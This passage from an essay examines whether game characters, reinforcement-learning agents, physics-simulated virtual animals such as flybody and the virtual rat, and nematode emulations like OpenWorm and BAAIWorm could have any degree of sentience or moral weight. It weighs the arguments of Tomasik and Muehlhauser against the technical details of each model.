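2. What makes an animal sentient is what these operations do together, such as pursuing goals, registering how well things are going, and sharing information within the brain.
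3. Some game characters do crude versions of the same things.
4. There is no sharp line between the crude versions and the sophisticated ones, so even the crude ones count as a trace of sentience.
5. Our moral concern should depend on the degree of sentience, so these characters matter a tiny amount.

Tomasik writes that if human sentience is a boulder, a present-day game character's might be a grain of sand. He thinks most characters matter about as much as plants and less than insects, though a few very elaborate ones might matter almost as much as the simplest insects.

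He supports his claim that characters do crude versions of what animals do with examples from games. Many characters have hit points, a number that falls when they are injured, and some act to keep it from falling. The source code of Doom 3 contains functions for facing an enemy and moving into position to attack. In the shooter F.E.A.R., characters search through their possible actions for a sequence that achieves a goal. Its designer described giving a soldier and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The rat has no way of attacking, so it can't form a plan to kill the enemy and patrols instead.

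Tomasik sorts game characters using a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We take the "physical stance" when we predict what a thing will do from physical processes, as with a falling rock, and the "intentional stance" when we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the teaching game Squirrel Eat Squirrel, which has 396 lines of code, squirrels drift at random. The player's squirrel eats the smaller ones, and the larger ones hurt it. Tomasik thinks the physical stance is enough here, since planets colliding with asteroids behave much the same way. The Hammer Bros. in Super Mario Bros. turn to face Mario and eventually chase him, so it starts to be useful to say they want to hit him.

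By this test, Stark's sheep belong with the squirrels, while Mesa's sheep are closer to the Hammer Bros. because of one short function. That function is probably not enough to produce a mind. Tomasik himself says that being able to predict something with the intentional stance doesn't obviously mean we should care about it.

If physicalism is true, animals and game characters are both made of unfeeling parts, so having unfeeling parts doesn't stop something from being sentient. This only removes an objection to the idea that game characters could be sentient. Bicycles have unfeeling parts too, so the rest of the argument has to show what game characters have that bicycles lack.

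### Whether a variable can stand for pain

Hit points and "energy" are numbers that programmers have named. In his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser tests whether such names matter. He writes a short program that repeatedly adds 1 to a variable called "my_pain" and prints the result, then renames the variable "my_pleasure" and then "flibbertygibbets". The three versions differ only in the text they print. Muehlhauser concludes that the program feels nothing and that he has no reason to care about it.

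The name of a variable is therefore no evidence of what it represents, and how the program uses it is a better guide. In another essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines an agent that keeps repeating an action while its rewards are 0011, 0110 and 0111, and stops after they change to 1111, 1011 and 1000. The simplest interpretation is that binary numbers starting with 1 are negative in this program. He relates this to theories that a representation's content depends on the function of the systems that produce or use it.

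On this approach, the sheep's energy, E, has a slightly better claim to represent something than "my_pain" does, because it would record the balance between grass eaten and steps taken whatever it was called. That makes it informative to a modeller, but the sheep's rules for moving, eating and reproducing never use it, so it is hard to see how it could represent hunger *for the sheep*. The real worm's hunger signal, by contrast, changes what the worm does.

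In the colony game RimWorld, both human characters and animals have a variable called "pain". According to RimWorld Wiki's *Pain*, the game adds up the pain from each injury, so a burn of 30 damage points causes a human character 30 × 0.01875 = 0.5625, or 56.25 percent, pain. At that level, the character's mood drops by 15 points. Pain above 10 percent also reduces a variable called "consciousness", here by (0.5625 − 0.1)/2.25, or about 21 percent. At 80 percent pain, an ordinary character collapses.

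RimWorld's pain would have these effects even if the designers renamed the variable, so it is a better candidate for representing something than "my_pain". It combines information about injuries, and it changes the character's general condition. But a character with the "masochist" trait gains 15 points of mood from the same burn. Whether pain is good or bad for a character therefore depends on the sign of one number in a table. Calling that number "mood" is no better evidence of feeling than calling another one "pain". To find out whether the character is worse off, we would have to ask what mood does, and then what those effects do.

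Critics of Tomasik often object that game characters don't monitor their own states in any sophisticated way. He replies that monitoring is only one part of emotion. The psychologist Klaus Scherer lists five parts: evaluating events, regulating the body, preparing to act, expressing the reaction, and monitoring the whole process, which he identifies with subjective feeling. Tomasik asks why only monitoring should matter, and compares this view to caring about a manager but not the workers. This is a fair challenge to theories that make monitoring essential, but it doesn't strengthen the case for sentience in Stark's sheep, because they have nothing recognisable as any of the other four parts.

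### Query optimisers, corporations and falling stones

Many things other than game characters pursue goals in this loose sense. Tomasik points out that the intentional stance also works for search engines, corporations and query optimisers (programs that look for an efficient way to answer a database request). In *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, he adds processes that a computer's operating system shuts down before they finish. *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) includes automated stock trading. If a simulated wolf has some moral weight under this argument, all of these seem to have some as well.

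The philosopher John Searle thinks this kind of reasoning leads to absurdity. If behaving *as if* one had goals were enough for having them, a falling stone would want to reach the centre of the earth. Tomasik accepts this conclusion. He sees only differences of degree between a stone, a thermostat and an animal, and he says his essay isn't meant to show that game characters matter more than other software.

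Muehlhauser raised a related objection in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016*. He and Tomasik agree that consciousness has no sharp boundary, but Muehlhauser thinks a system needs certain features, interacting in the right way, to have any consciousness at all. Tomasik thinks everything fits the concept of consciousness at least slightly, because everything is some finite distance from the clearest examples. Muehlhauser calls this "pan-everythingism about everything" and replies that we don't use other concepts this way. Furniture is a vague concept, he says, but an electron isn't furniture even slightly.

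Tomasik answers that tiny degrees of sentience can matter when the numbers are large enough. An agent that wanted as many tables as possible might have to choose between one table and an enormous number of electrons, so it would have to decide whether an electron counts as a very small fraction of a table. This gives the agent a reason to settle the question, but it could do so by deciding that electrons count for zero.

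I think this is the weakest part of the argument. No sharp line separates game characters from animals, but the simplest characters could still have no sentience at all, just as the lack of a sharp line between bald and hairy people doesn't make everyone slightly bald. Tomasik can reply that, on his view, consciousness is something we attribute to physical systems, so we partly choose how far to extend it. But someone who thinks there is a fact about whether the sheep feels anything will want evidence about the sheep itself.

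Tomasik argues that the deaths of simple characters could add up to something serious even if each character has only a trace of sentience. Some people think that trivial pains, like pinpricks, never add up to something as bad as torture, but he replies that a character's death isn't like a pinprick. He separates how bad an experience is relative to the individual, S, from the individual's moral weight, w, and applies the threshold for counting an experience, T, to S alone. If S is 90, T is 10 and w is one millionth, a million such deaths add up to 90. They would add up to nothing if the threshold applied to w × S.

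He justifies the high value of S by saying that the character, if it could understand the choice, would give up almost anything to avoid being shot. This test has no clear meaning for Stark's sheep. The program doesn't specify any preferences, so we would have to invent them before asking what the sheep would give up.

### Appearance and implementation

Tomasik thinks the computations behind a game's images matter. When an actor is stabbed in a play, the sword goes under his armpit and nobody is hurt, whereas a game character does lose hit points, and the loss can change what it does next. But if a designer has scripted a scream, with nothing in the character to produce it, the scream is closer to acting. Tomasik also gives recordings of games less moral weight, because they contain the images without the computations that decide how a character reacts.

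In the sheep model, the display is separate from the rules that govern the sheep. NetLogo users can fix the random numbers so that a run repeats exactly. Someone could save every position from such a run and play them back as an animation, which would look identical but contain no rule for energy or eating. Users can also run the model with the display off, and sheep still starve. If their deaths matter at all, they should matter just as much when the display is off, and the animation should matter less or not at all.

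One explanation for the difference is that the running model would have responded differently to different events. If the patch had been green at step 6, the sheep would have lived, whereas nothing could change what happens in the animation. Tomasik gives this some weight but doesn't want to make it a strict requirement. He imagines taking a conscious program, fixing its input, and deleting the code that never runs on that input. The shortened program performs nearly the same operations, and it would be strange if deleting unused code took away an experience.

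Muehlhauser also cares about how a program works inside. In the 2016 conversation, Tomasik suggested that a program's consciousness might be measured very roughly by comparing its number of lines or steps with what a brain-like artificial intelligence would need. He suggested that qualitative changes in what the program does would count too. Muehlhauser's counterexample was a giant table that imitates a person's behaviour by storing a response to every possible input. It might use far more computational steps than a human brain, but he wouldn't care about it morally.

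## Virtual animals with realistic bodies and trained controllers

Neuroscientists build virtual animals with far more detailed bodies than the sheep in *Wolf Sheep Predation*. A neural network learns to move each body by earning numerical rewards. Brian Tomasik has argued that such rewards give even simple programs a little moral importance. If he is right, a virtual fly could matter morally even if it copies none of a real fly's neurons.

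### Building a fly that can walk

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) describe a fruit fly model called flybody in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*. They took a female fly apart, imaged the pieces under a microscope and traced 67 body parts, which they connected at 66 joints. To estimate each part's weight, they weighed 52 flies in two batches, then removed the wings, legs, heads and thoraxes in turn and weighed what was left. The model weighs just under a milligram and has 102 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, such as the bending of one leg joint.

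The team then put the body into MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how objects move under gravity, contact and other forces. Simulated motors called actuators turn the joints, and adhesive feet let the fly walk on steep surfaces. Vaxenburg and colleagues warn against reading biological meaning into the signals that control these motors, because real muscles work differently.

The model also has simulated senses. Each eye is a 32-by-32-pixel camera, and other sensors measure balance, touch and joint positions. Many of these readings are numbers the physics engine has already calculated, such as the angle of a knee.

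A neural network called the controller converts the sensor readings into motor signals. For walking, it receives 286 numbers, mostly about the fly's own posture and movement, and produces 59. It also receives a steering command specifying how the body should move next. During imitation training, this command comes from a recording of a real fly, so the controller determines how the legs move but not where the fly goes.

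### The reward for copying a real animal

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, present a system that trains controllers for several species, and they write out the reward they use for the rat and the fly. At each time step t, the program compares the simulated animal with a recording and calculates:

r(t) = w₁p(t) + w₂o(t) + w₃j(t) + w₄e(t)

The four scores measure how well the body's position (p), its orientation (o), its joint angles (j) and the positions of its extremities (e), such as the paws, match the recording. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each score counts. Each score has the form exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the size of the error and σ sets how strict the score is. A perfect match scores 1, an error of σ scores about 0.61, and an error of 3σ scores about 0.01.

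Training aims to maximise the expected discounted reward over a run of T steps:

E[r(1) + γr(2) + γ²r(3) + … + γᵀ⁻¹r(T)]

E stands for the average over many possible runs, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one.

A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from a given situation. When an action leads to more reward than the critic predicted, the training algorithm makes that action more likely. Thousands of copies of the animal can practise at once, and the algorithm pools their results to update a single controller. If a body falls over or strays too far from the recording, the program ends that run and starts another.

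Researchers can also reward a virtual animal for completing a task. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained a second network to steer flybody through a winding trench using its eyes. The network earned reward for keeping flybody at a set speed and height. Hitting a wall ended the run, so the network could earn no more reward.

### What these animals can do

The flybody team had 53 seconds of recorded flight and about 80 minutes of recorded walking. On flight paths that the controller had not trained on, the model's median position error was 0.25 millimetres, less than a tenth of its body length. Its walking also closely matched that of real flies, except that it adjusted the stride of its front legs more when turning left than when turning right.

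NeuroMechFly, the other main fly model, has a body based on a micro-CT scan (a detailed X-ray image) of an adult female, according to FlyGym's *Simulating embodied sensorimotor control with NeuroMechFly v2*. In *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila*, Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues (2024) gave it eyes with 721 units each and odour sensors on its head. Only part of its behaviour is trained. Programmed oscillators set the rhythm of its legs, and hand-written rules help when a leg gets stuck. Reinforcement learning trained a higher-level controller to avoid an obstacle and reach an attractive odour across rough ground.

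The virtual rat has 74 degrees of freedom and 38 motors. According to *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, its 67 bones are based on average measurements from seven real rats. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 842 five-second clips of rats walking, rearing and grooming. After training, its typical error was about 10 millimetres, less than 5 percent of an adult rat's body length. Although the training clips lasted only five seconds, about 40 percent of its runs were still on track after two minutes.

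They trained four other bodies with the same system. The last column of the table shows how many simulated steps each needed to reach 95 percent of its best score.

| Body | Moving parts | Behaviour copied | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse forelimb | 4 degrees of freedom, 9 muscles | Reaching | 10 million |
| Fruit fly | 102 degrees of freedom, 61 motors in use | Walking | 120 million |
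| Stick insect | 42 degrees of freedom | Walking | 200 million |
| Rat | 74 degrees of freedom, 38 motors | Walking, rearing, grooming | 650 million |
| *C. elegans* | 24 joints, 95 muscles | Crawling forwards | 700 million |

The worm took the longest to train, even though it learned only to crawl forwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its many muscles made it hard to control. The difficulty of training a body is therefore a poor guide to how complicated the real animal's mind is.

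Training has also become fast. In *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics*, Leonardis, Thanawalla and colleagues (2025) report more than a million training steps per second for a simulated mouse forelimb. Realism has improved less evenly. In their review *The embodied brain*, Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) note that many simulated bodies still consist of rigid parts without detailed muscles or sense organs, and that the networks controlling them often have unrealistic connections.

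### Comparing the virtual rat with real brains

Zhang and colleagues call their method "emulation", but it produces simulations by the definition Zanichelli and colleagues use. The training rewards matching movements, regardless of what happens inside the network. One team even got a simulated fly body to walk realistically using a controller that included a worm's wiring diagram.

Activity in a trained network can still resemble activity in a brain in some respects. *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2024) compared a virtual rat's network with recordings from real rats. Harvard University (2024), which carried out the work with Google DeepMind, reported that activity in the network accurately predicted activity in the rats' brains.

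The corrected version of the study includes 2,654 neurons from the dorsolateral striatum and 1,177 from the motor cortex, two regions involved in controlling movement. It lists 1,788 of the striatal neurons and 1,095 of the cortical neurons as predicted. These counts don't measure how close the match was for each neuron. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) describes a more informative result, which is that the virtual rat's networks fitted the recordings better than alternative models of what the neurons represent.

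Nobody copied these neurons into the network, so a trained controller can share some of a brain's organisation simply because it has to solve the same problem, in this case how to produce the forces needed for a given movement. The result gives no direct evidence about feeling, because the rat did not have to solve any problem that involved pain.

Training the virtual rat to copy an injured rat might not change this. Zhang's controller receives the next five steps of the recorded movement as a target. If the recorded rat limped because its paw was hurt, the controller could learn to limp by following the target, without receiving any signal of injury.

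### Tomasik's argument about reward

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that programs trained by reward deserve "a very small but nonzero degree of ethical consideration". As in his essay on game characters, he starts from the view that sentience comes in degrees. He then argues that reinforcement learning is a simplified version of a process in animal brains, and that this process is closely connected with an animal's welfare.

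The best evidence for the resemblance comes from dopamine, a chemical that many brains use in learning. A common learning algorithm calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the reward the program expected from its previous situation, r is the reward it has just received, and V(s′) is the reward it expects from its new situation. Suppose an animal expected 0.5 and receives nothing yet, but reaches a place from which it expects 0.8. With γ at 0.99, δ is 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.5, or about 0.29. This is better than expected, so the animal becomes more likely to repeat the action that led there. Short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain follow the same pattern.

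Tomasik thinks reward matters to welfare because it defines what an agent is trying to achieve, and because pleasure and pain seem to play a similar role in animals. He guesses that, per learning update, a fruit fly matters thousands of times more than a reinforcement-learning program, though he says he made up the number. Teaching flybody to walk took about 100 million updates of the controller. At a thousand to one, that would matter as much as 100,000 learning updates in a real fly. For readers who think sentience is all or nothing, he replaces the small degree of sentience with a small probability of it.

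The resemblance to dopamine supports the claim about learning much better than the claim about welfare. Tomasik distinguishes learning from liking and wanting. Once an animal has learned that a signal predicts food, its dopamine rises at the signal, although people find that most of the pleasure comes from eating. He suggests that r might correspond to liking, δ to learning, and the tendency to act to wanting. He also mentions the ventral pallidum, a brain area that seems to amplify liking, but Aldarondo and colleagues compared the virtual rat with two other regions.

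### Whether a negative reward would hurt

Tomasik shows that even if reward amounted to pleasure or pain, we couldn't simply assume that positive numbers feel good and negative numbers feel bad. Suppose an agent's life always lasts the same number of steps, and every reward is zero or negative. Adding a large enough constant to each reward makes them all positive. Every course of action gains the same total, so the best actions stay the same. It would be absurd if this change turned a life of suffering into a happy one.

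The sign of the reward matters when a run can end early, as it can for the virtual rat. If the rat gets a reward of 0.8 at each step, its reward without discounting totals 80 if it stays up for 100 steps and only 8 if it falls after ten. If every reward is reduced by 1, the totals become −20 for staying up and −2 for falling, so training would favour falling as soon as possible.

Tomasik considers dividing good from bad by calling a reward negative if the agent would do better to stop. He rejects the idea because pain would still feel different from pleasure to someone who knew exactly when they were going to die. For the rat, the dividing line also depends on the programmer's decision to restart the run after a fall.

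He prefers to distinguish between what an agent seeks and what it avoids, but admits that the distinction is often unclear. A program that balances a pole could be seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one. In NeuroMechFly's odour task, Wang-Chen and colleagues multiplied the readings for attractive and aversive odours by weights of opposite sign, which made the fly turn towards the attractive odour and away from the aversive one. This is valence in the behavioural sense that worm researchers use, and the weights give no reason to think that the fly finds the aversive odour unpleasant.

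### What is left when training ends

After flybody is trained, researchers can switch off the reward calculation and the critic, and the fly will walk exactly as before. Even during training, the controller never received the reward as an input. Zhang's controller does receive the difference between its posture and the target posture, which is closely related to the reward, but uses it only to determine where to move next.

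Reward in these systems is therefore more like natural selection than like a treat given to a dog. Selection shaped animals' nervous systems without the animals having to detect it. In some animals it produced pain, so a process can produce sentience without being felt. But to find out whether training has done this, we would have to examine the controller it produced, and we can infer very little from the rewards the controller earned.

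Tomasik anticipates part of this objection. He imagines an elderly woman whose brain can no longer learn from reward but who still acts on what she learned before. She could still be a friend and talk about her experiences, and he would care about her as much as before. He takes this as a reason to care about programs whose learning has been switched off.

The example shows that learning from reward isn't necessary for sentience, but it doesn't show that having once learned from reward is enough. As Tomasik notes, the woman would probably still have brain systems that mark events as good or bad. Flybody's closest equivalent was the critic, which predicted how much reward would follow, and the finished fly runs without it.

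It is also hard to say whose pleasure the reward would be during training. When thousands of virtual rats practise together, a fall by one changes the controller that all of them use next. Tomasik accepts that such pooled updates are biologically unrealistic, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not try to model how real animals learn. These differences weaken the comparison with an animal that learns from its own injuries, though someone who thinks the exact form of learning doesn't matter could set them aside.

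### What a designer could add

Leaving reward aside, these animals lack several things that make injury bad for a real animal. The flybody model can sense touch, but impacts can't damage it, and it has no sensor for damage. In Zhang's system, only the rat's paws and skull can collide with the ground, so if the rat fell over, part of its flank would pass through the ground. Neither animal gets hungry or tired.

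The flybody controller also has no memory. It is a feedforward network, in which signals pass through once without being stored, so the same inputs always produce the same motor signals. After a blow, the body might still be tumbling, but once it recovered its posture, the controller would behave as if the blow had never happened. Real worms, by contrast, keep moving fast well after a shock has ended.

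A designer could add all of these features with ordinary programming:

| Missing feature | One way to add it |
|---|---|
| Sense of injury | Give each leg a damage level that rises after hard impacts, weakens its motors and feeds into the controller |
| Bodily needs | Add a store of energy that movement uses up and food replaces |
| Lasting state | Use a recurrent network, in which earlier activity feeds back and affects later activity |
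| Evaluation after training | Keep the critic running and send its predictions to the controller |
| Learning from experience | Let each animal's own rewards keep changing its controller |

Almani and colleagues describe recurrent networks that control a simulated macaque arm. Tomasik cites a shooting game whose designers trained a character with a penalty of 1 for being killed and 0.000002 for being wounded. The penalties trained the character to avoid injury but, like flybody's reward, they could do this without the character ever sensing them.

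Adding the features one by one would be weak evidence of sentience. Tomasik describes a simple robot that measures light, temperature and its own energy, and broadcasts to the rest of its program whichever reading is furthest from its usual level of reward. The robot fits the outline of a leading theory of consciousness, yet most people would deny that it feels anything. He compares this to gaming a performance target, because once we choose a simple test for sentience, someone can build a trivial program that passes it. He would find it more convincing if a system passed many varied tests using algorithms that weren't designed just to pass them.

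A virtual rat that combined a damage level, an energy store and a memory could learn for itself to keep weight off an injured paw, and to put weight on it again when hungry enough. Unlike a limp copied from a recording, this behaviour would depend on the state of the rat's own body. It still wouldn't show whether the rat felt anything, because the rat could have learned it from an unfelt reward signal, as could the bumblebees at the heated feeders.

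## Nematode emulation: OpenWorm and later worm models

Flybody's controller learned to walk without copying any part of a fly's nervous system. Most people who model the nematode *C. elegans* start instead from the worm's neurons and the connections between them. A complete model of this kind would contain every circuit that biologists have linked to the worm's hunger and its responses to harm, even if the modeller hadn't thought about them.

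The nematode *C. elegans* looked like the easiest animal to copy. An adult hermaphrodite, the more common sex, is about a millimetre long and has 959 body cells, including 302 neurons and the 95 muscle cells that bend its body. The nervous system varies little from worm to worm, so researchers can pool data from many animals. An ordinary computer can simulate 302 neurons.

Biologists have also had a wiring diagram since 1986, when John White and colleagues published one after 15 years of work. Zanichelli and colleagues recount that the team's computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a chemical that acts on another, and about 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. Another 2,000 connections run from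 neurons to muscles.

### OpenWorm's nervous system and body

OpenWorm began in 2011 as a volunteer project to build a complete virtual worm. By 2018 it had more than 90 contributors in 16 countries and no central funding (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, *OpenWorm*, 2018). The project's members decided that the model needed no more detail than biologists had already put into separate models of the worm's parts. The smallest parts it includes are ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane.

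The project has two main programs. One, c302, generates the nervous system, and the other, Sibernetic, simulates the body and the fluid around it. When Gleeson, Lung and colleagues introduced c302 in 2018, nobody knew how much detail a model needed to reproduce the worm's behaviour. They therefore designed it to build networks from the same wiring diagram with different kinds of neuron, as OpenWorm's *c302* sets out:

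| Version | Model neuron | Synapses respond to | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Point neuron | Spikes | Testing the wiring only |
| B | Point neuron with an added activity variable | Spikes | Contributors' extensions |
| C | One compartment with ion channels | Spikes | General work |
| C1 | One compartment with ion channels | Any change in voltage | Driving the simulated body |
| D | Several compartments with ion channels | Spikes | Specialised studies |

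The default is C1. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), a design document for the nervous system, gives the rule for each neuron's voltage V:

C dV/dt = I_channels + I_synapses + I_junctions + I_injected

C is the membrane's capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage. The first current is the total through the neuron's four types of ion channel, the next two come from chemical synapses and gap junctions, and the modeller can inject the last one. A variable s, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a synapse is active:

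ds/dt = kσ((V_pre − V_th)/δ)(1 − s) − s/τ

V_pre is the sending neuron's voltage, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The constants k and τ set how fast the synapse switches on and off. With OpenWorm's values for V_th and δ, σ is about 0.12 when V_pre is −10 millivolts and 0.5 when it is 0 millivolts. A small rise in the sending neuron's voltage therefore sends a small signal without a spike.

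c302 uses the neurons' activity to calculate the calcium level in each muscle cell, which Sibernetic converts into a contraction force. Sibernetic represents the worm and its surroundings as about 100,000 particles that push on their neighbours, so a contracting muscle bends the body and the body pushes against the fluid. Sibernetic sends no information back to c302, so hitting the simulated body would not change the neurons' activity.

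In Gleeson and colleagues' model, waves of muscle contraction travelled from head to tail, alternating between the worm's back and belly, as they do when a real worm crawls forwards. The network could pass a wave along the body but didn't generate the rhythm, which the researchers supplied by sending regular pulses of current to two motor neurons and the head muscles. They also added connections between neighbouring motor neurons to stand in for the worm's sense of its own bending.

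Sarma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the model's level of detail was "inadequate for biological research". Progress since then is hard to judge. In a February roadmap, OpenWorm (2026) reports that the model's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15 percent of a real worm's, but also lists the software for making this comparison as broken. The standard run covers 15 milliseconds, far too little time for a worm to complete a bend.

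### The Lego robot

In OpenWorm's best-known demonstration, from its early years, members connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a Lego robot. Smithsonian magazine's *We've Put a Worm's Mind in a Lego Robot's Body* describes how a sonar sensor replaced the worm's nose neurons, and motors on the robot's left and right replaced the motor neurons along the worm's two sides. The robot stopped when the builders stimulated its "nose", moved forwards or backwards when they triggered its touch sensors, and moved forwards when they triggered its food sensor. Nobody had explicitly programmed these responses.

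This is weak evidence that the program worked like a worm. The builders chose which sensors fed which neurons and which neurons drove which motor, and they simplified the neurons' firing thresholds. A robot that can only go forwards, go backwards or stop will also look like a worm fairly often, and a few lines of code could make it back away from a wall. If the worm's wiring produced the behavior, the robot should have behaved less like a worm with the same connections shuffled at random.

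OpenWorm's *Archived Projects & Historical Context* now calls the robot a "historical demonstration". OpenWorm still thinks the robot proved that a network derived from a connectome can produce meaningful behaviour in a simple body, but acknowledges that its early prototypes had no quantitative standard for success.

### BAAIWorm

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a simulated worm whose neurons and body affect each other. The worm senses the concentration of food around it, its neurons respond and drive the muscles, and the resulting movement changes the concentration it senses next. The body consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra and 96 muscles. A real worm has 95 muscles, but the modellers used four equal groups of 24 for symmetry, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*.

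The team's centre describes the network as the worm's entire 302-neuron system, but Zanichelli and colleagues say the model has 136 neurons, or 45 percent of the total. Each is much more detailed than a neuron in OpenWorm's default version, with many compartments that are each less than two micrometres long. The model includes 14 types of ion channel.

Zhao and colleagues fitted the model in stages. They began with five neurons for which they had patch-clamp recordings, which measure the current through a single cell's membrane, and checked that the model neurons responded to voltage in the same way. They gave the other neurons parameters according to their function. Then they repeatedly adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of model neurons was about as correlated as that of the same pairs in recordings of real worms. The mean squared error of these correlations was 0.076,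 so a typical error was about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The finished worm zigzags towards food realistically. When the team removed its synapses, its gap junctions or the branches of its neurons, network activity changed and the worm moved forwards less well. The movement therefore depends on the model's connections, but those connections may not work as they do in a real worm. The fitting procedure could set synaptic properties to whatever gave the right activity, without being strictly constrained by which chemical each neuron releases. A 2004 study by Prinz and colleagues, listed in OpenWorm's *Master Reference List*, reported that very different settings can produce similar activity in a network. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, BAAIWorm is partly an emulation and partly a simulation, because its wiring comes from the animal but its connection strengths were fitted to match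 outputs.

### Worm circuits on the Loihi 2 chip

In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) simulated all 302 of the worm's neurons on Loihi 2, an Intel research chip whose processing units communicate by spikes. They used the simplest version of c302, with point neurons and 3,119 connections, and left out the muscles and body. For 300 milliseconds of simulated time, they stimulated two neurons that detect touch near the worm's tail.

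Only those two neurons fired. Another 16 changed voltage without firing, and the remaining 284 did nothing. The chip finished in 0.026 seconds, almost 12 times faster than real time, whereas a small conventional computer took 31 seconds and used about 2,000 times as much energy. The whole network fitted into two-thirds of a megabyte.

Rosen and colleagues showed that existing models could run on this kind of chip. Their result also shows that computing power is not what limits worm models. If a worm model did have some moral status, people could run enormous numbers of them cheaply, although almost the whole nervous system was idle in this simulation.

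### Why a complete wiring diagram was not enough

A microscope image shows where two neurons form a synapse, but not how strong the synapse is or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. The same wiring diagram can therefore fit circuits that behave differently. Suppose a neuron receives five synapses from neuron A and three from neuron B. If each synapse excites it with a strength of 1, their combined effect is 8. If B's synapses inhibit it instead, the combined effect is 2, and if they are also twice as strong as A's, it is −1.

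To fill this gap, OpenWorm gives every chemical synapse the same strength, while Rosen and colleagues used the number of anatomical connections between two neurons as a substitute for strength. In 2024, Wang and colleagues identified the chemical released at each synapse. This tells biologists more about the signs, but the same chemical can excite one neuron and inhibit another, depending on the receiving cell's receptors. The wiring also varies between worms, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age.

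Most of the worm's neurons also don't spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and they pass on signals of every size. A spiking model doesn't transmit voltage changes below the firing threshold, which is why the signal from the tail died out so quickly on the Loihi 2 chip. The 16 neurons that changed voltage without firing on the chip could have passed on a signal in a real worm. For this reason, OpenWorm considers spiking point neurons inappropriate for *C. elegans*.

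Modelling smooth voltages properly requires knowing which ion channels each neuron has and how they behave. OpenWorm sorts the worm's neurons into 128 classes, and about 121 of them have no patch-clamp recordings. Its default version therefore gives all 302 neurons the same four channels, with settings taken from a model of the worm's muscle. Better settings alone would not be enough for some neurons. OpenWorm's *DD027* (2026) notes that one neuron, RIA, has separate calcium signals in different parts of the cell, which a single-compartment model can't represent. Another, AWA, fires spikes, unlike most of the worm's neurons.

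Many signals bypass the wiring. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can spread beyond the synapse and affect any neuron with a suitable receptor. Their effects can last from seconds to hours. A 2023 map in OpenWorm's reference list shows 31,479 interactions between peptides and receptors, about six times the number of chemical synapses that White's team counted. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

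Modellers could work out some of these unknowns from recordings of the whole nervous system, but even the best recordings cover only about half the neurons. For one of the largest datasets, Atanas and colleagues filmed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, recording about 150 neurons in the head 1.7 times per second. A worm's body bends and stretches as it moves, which makes individual cells hard to track.

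Simeon and colleagues tried to predict the worm's neural activity without using its wiring diagram. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. In the type of network that improved most steadily, doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57. At that rate, reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take nearly five doublings, or recordings from about 8,400 worms. The network would still predict only the worm's spontaneous neural activity, without any sensory input or resulting movement.

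### Stimulating neurons one at a time

A more direct way to find out how neurons affect one another is to activate one and watch the rest. Randi and colleagues did this in 2023 with worms whose neurons respond to light. They activated single neurons in the head while imaging the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. That is about a quarter of the 90,902 pairs (302 × 301) in the whole nervous system, counting each direction separately.

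Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram didn't predict, partly because neurons also signal outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues note that many of the fast effects depended on the release of packets that typically contain neuropeptides. The usual division between fast signalling by synapses and slow adjustment by peptides is therefore too simple for the worm.

Modellers can test their models against these measurements. OpenWorm plans to reject changes to its model if the pattern of correlations between the simulated neurons correlates with Randi's data at 0.5 or less. This is a modest standard, since a correlation of 0.5 means the model accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Some neuroscientists also want to measure how every neuron responds to its inputs, which would probably take thousands of hours of experiments.

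### How the models compare with a living worm

| Model | Level of detail | Neurons | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lego robot | Connectome-based point neurons in a robot | 302 | Stops, advances or reverses when a sensor is triggered |
| OpenWorm's default version | Biophysical | 302 | Crawls forwards to a rhythm the modellers supply |
| BAAIWorm | Biophysical | 136 | Zigzags towards food |
| Loihi 2 network | Connectome-based point neurons | 302 | None |

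None of these is a minimal brain emulation, the simplest model that Zanichelli and colleagues would call an emulation. BAAIWorm has too few neurons. OpenWorm's default version and the Loihi 2 network include all the neurons but don't distinguish between cell types, and the Lego robot's program was at least as crude.

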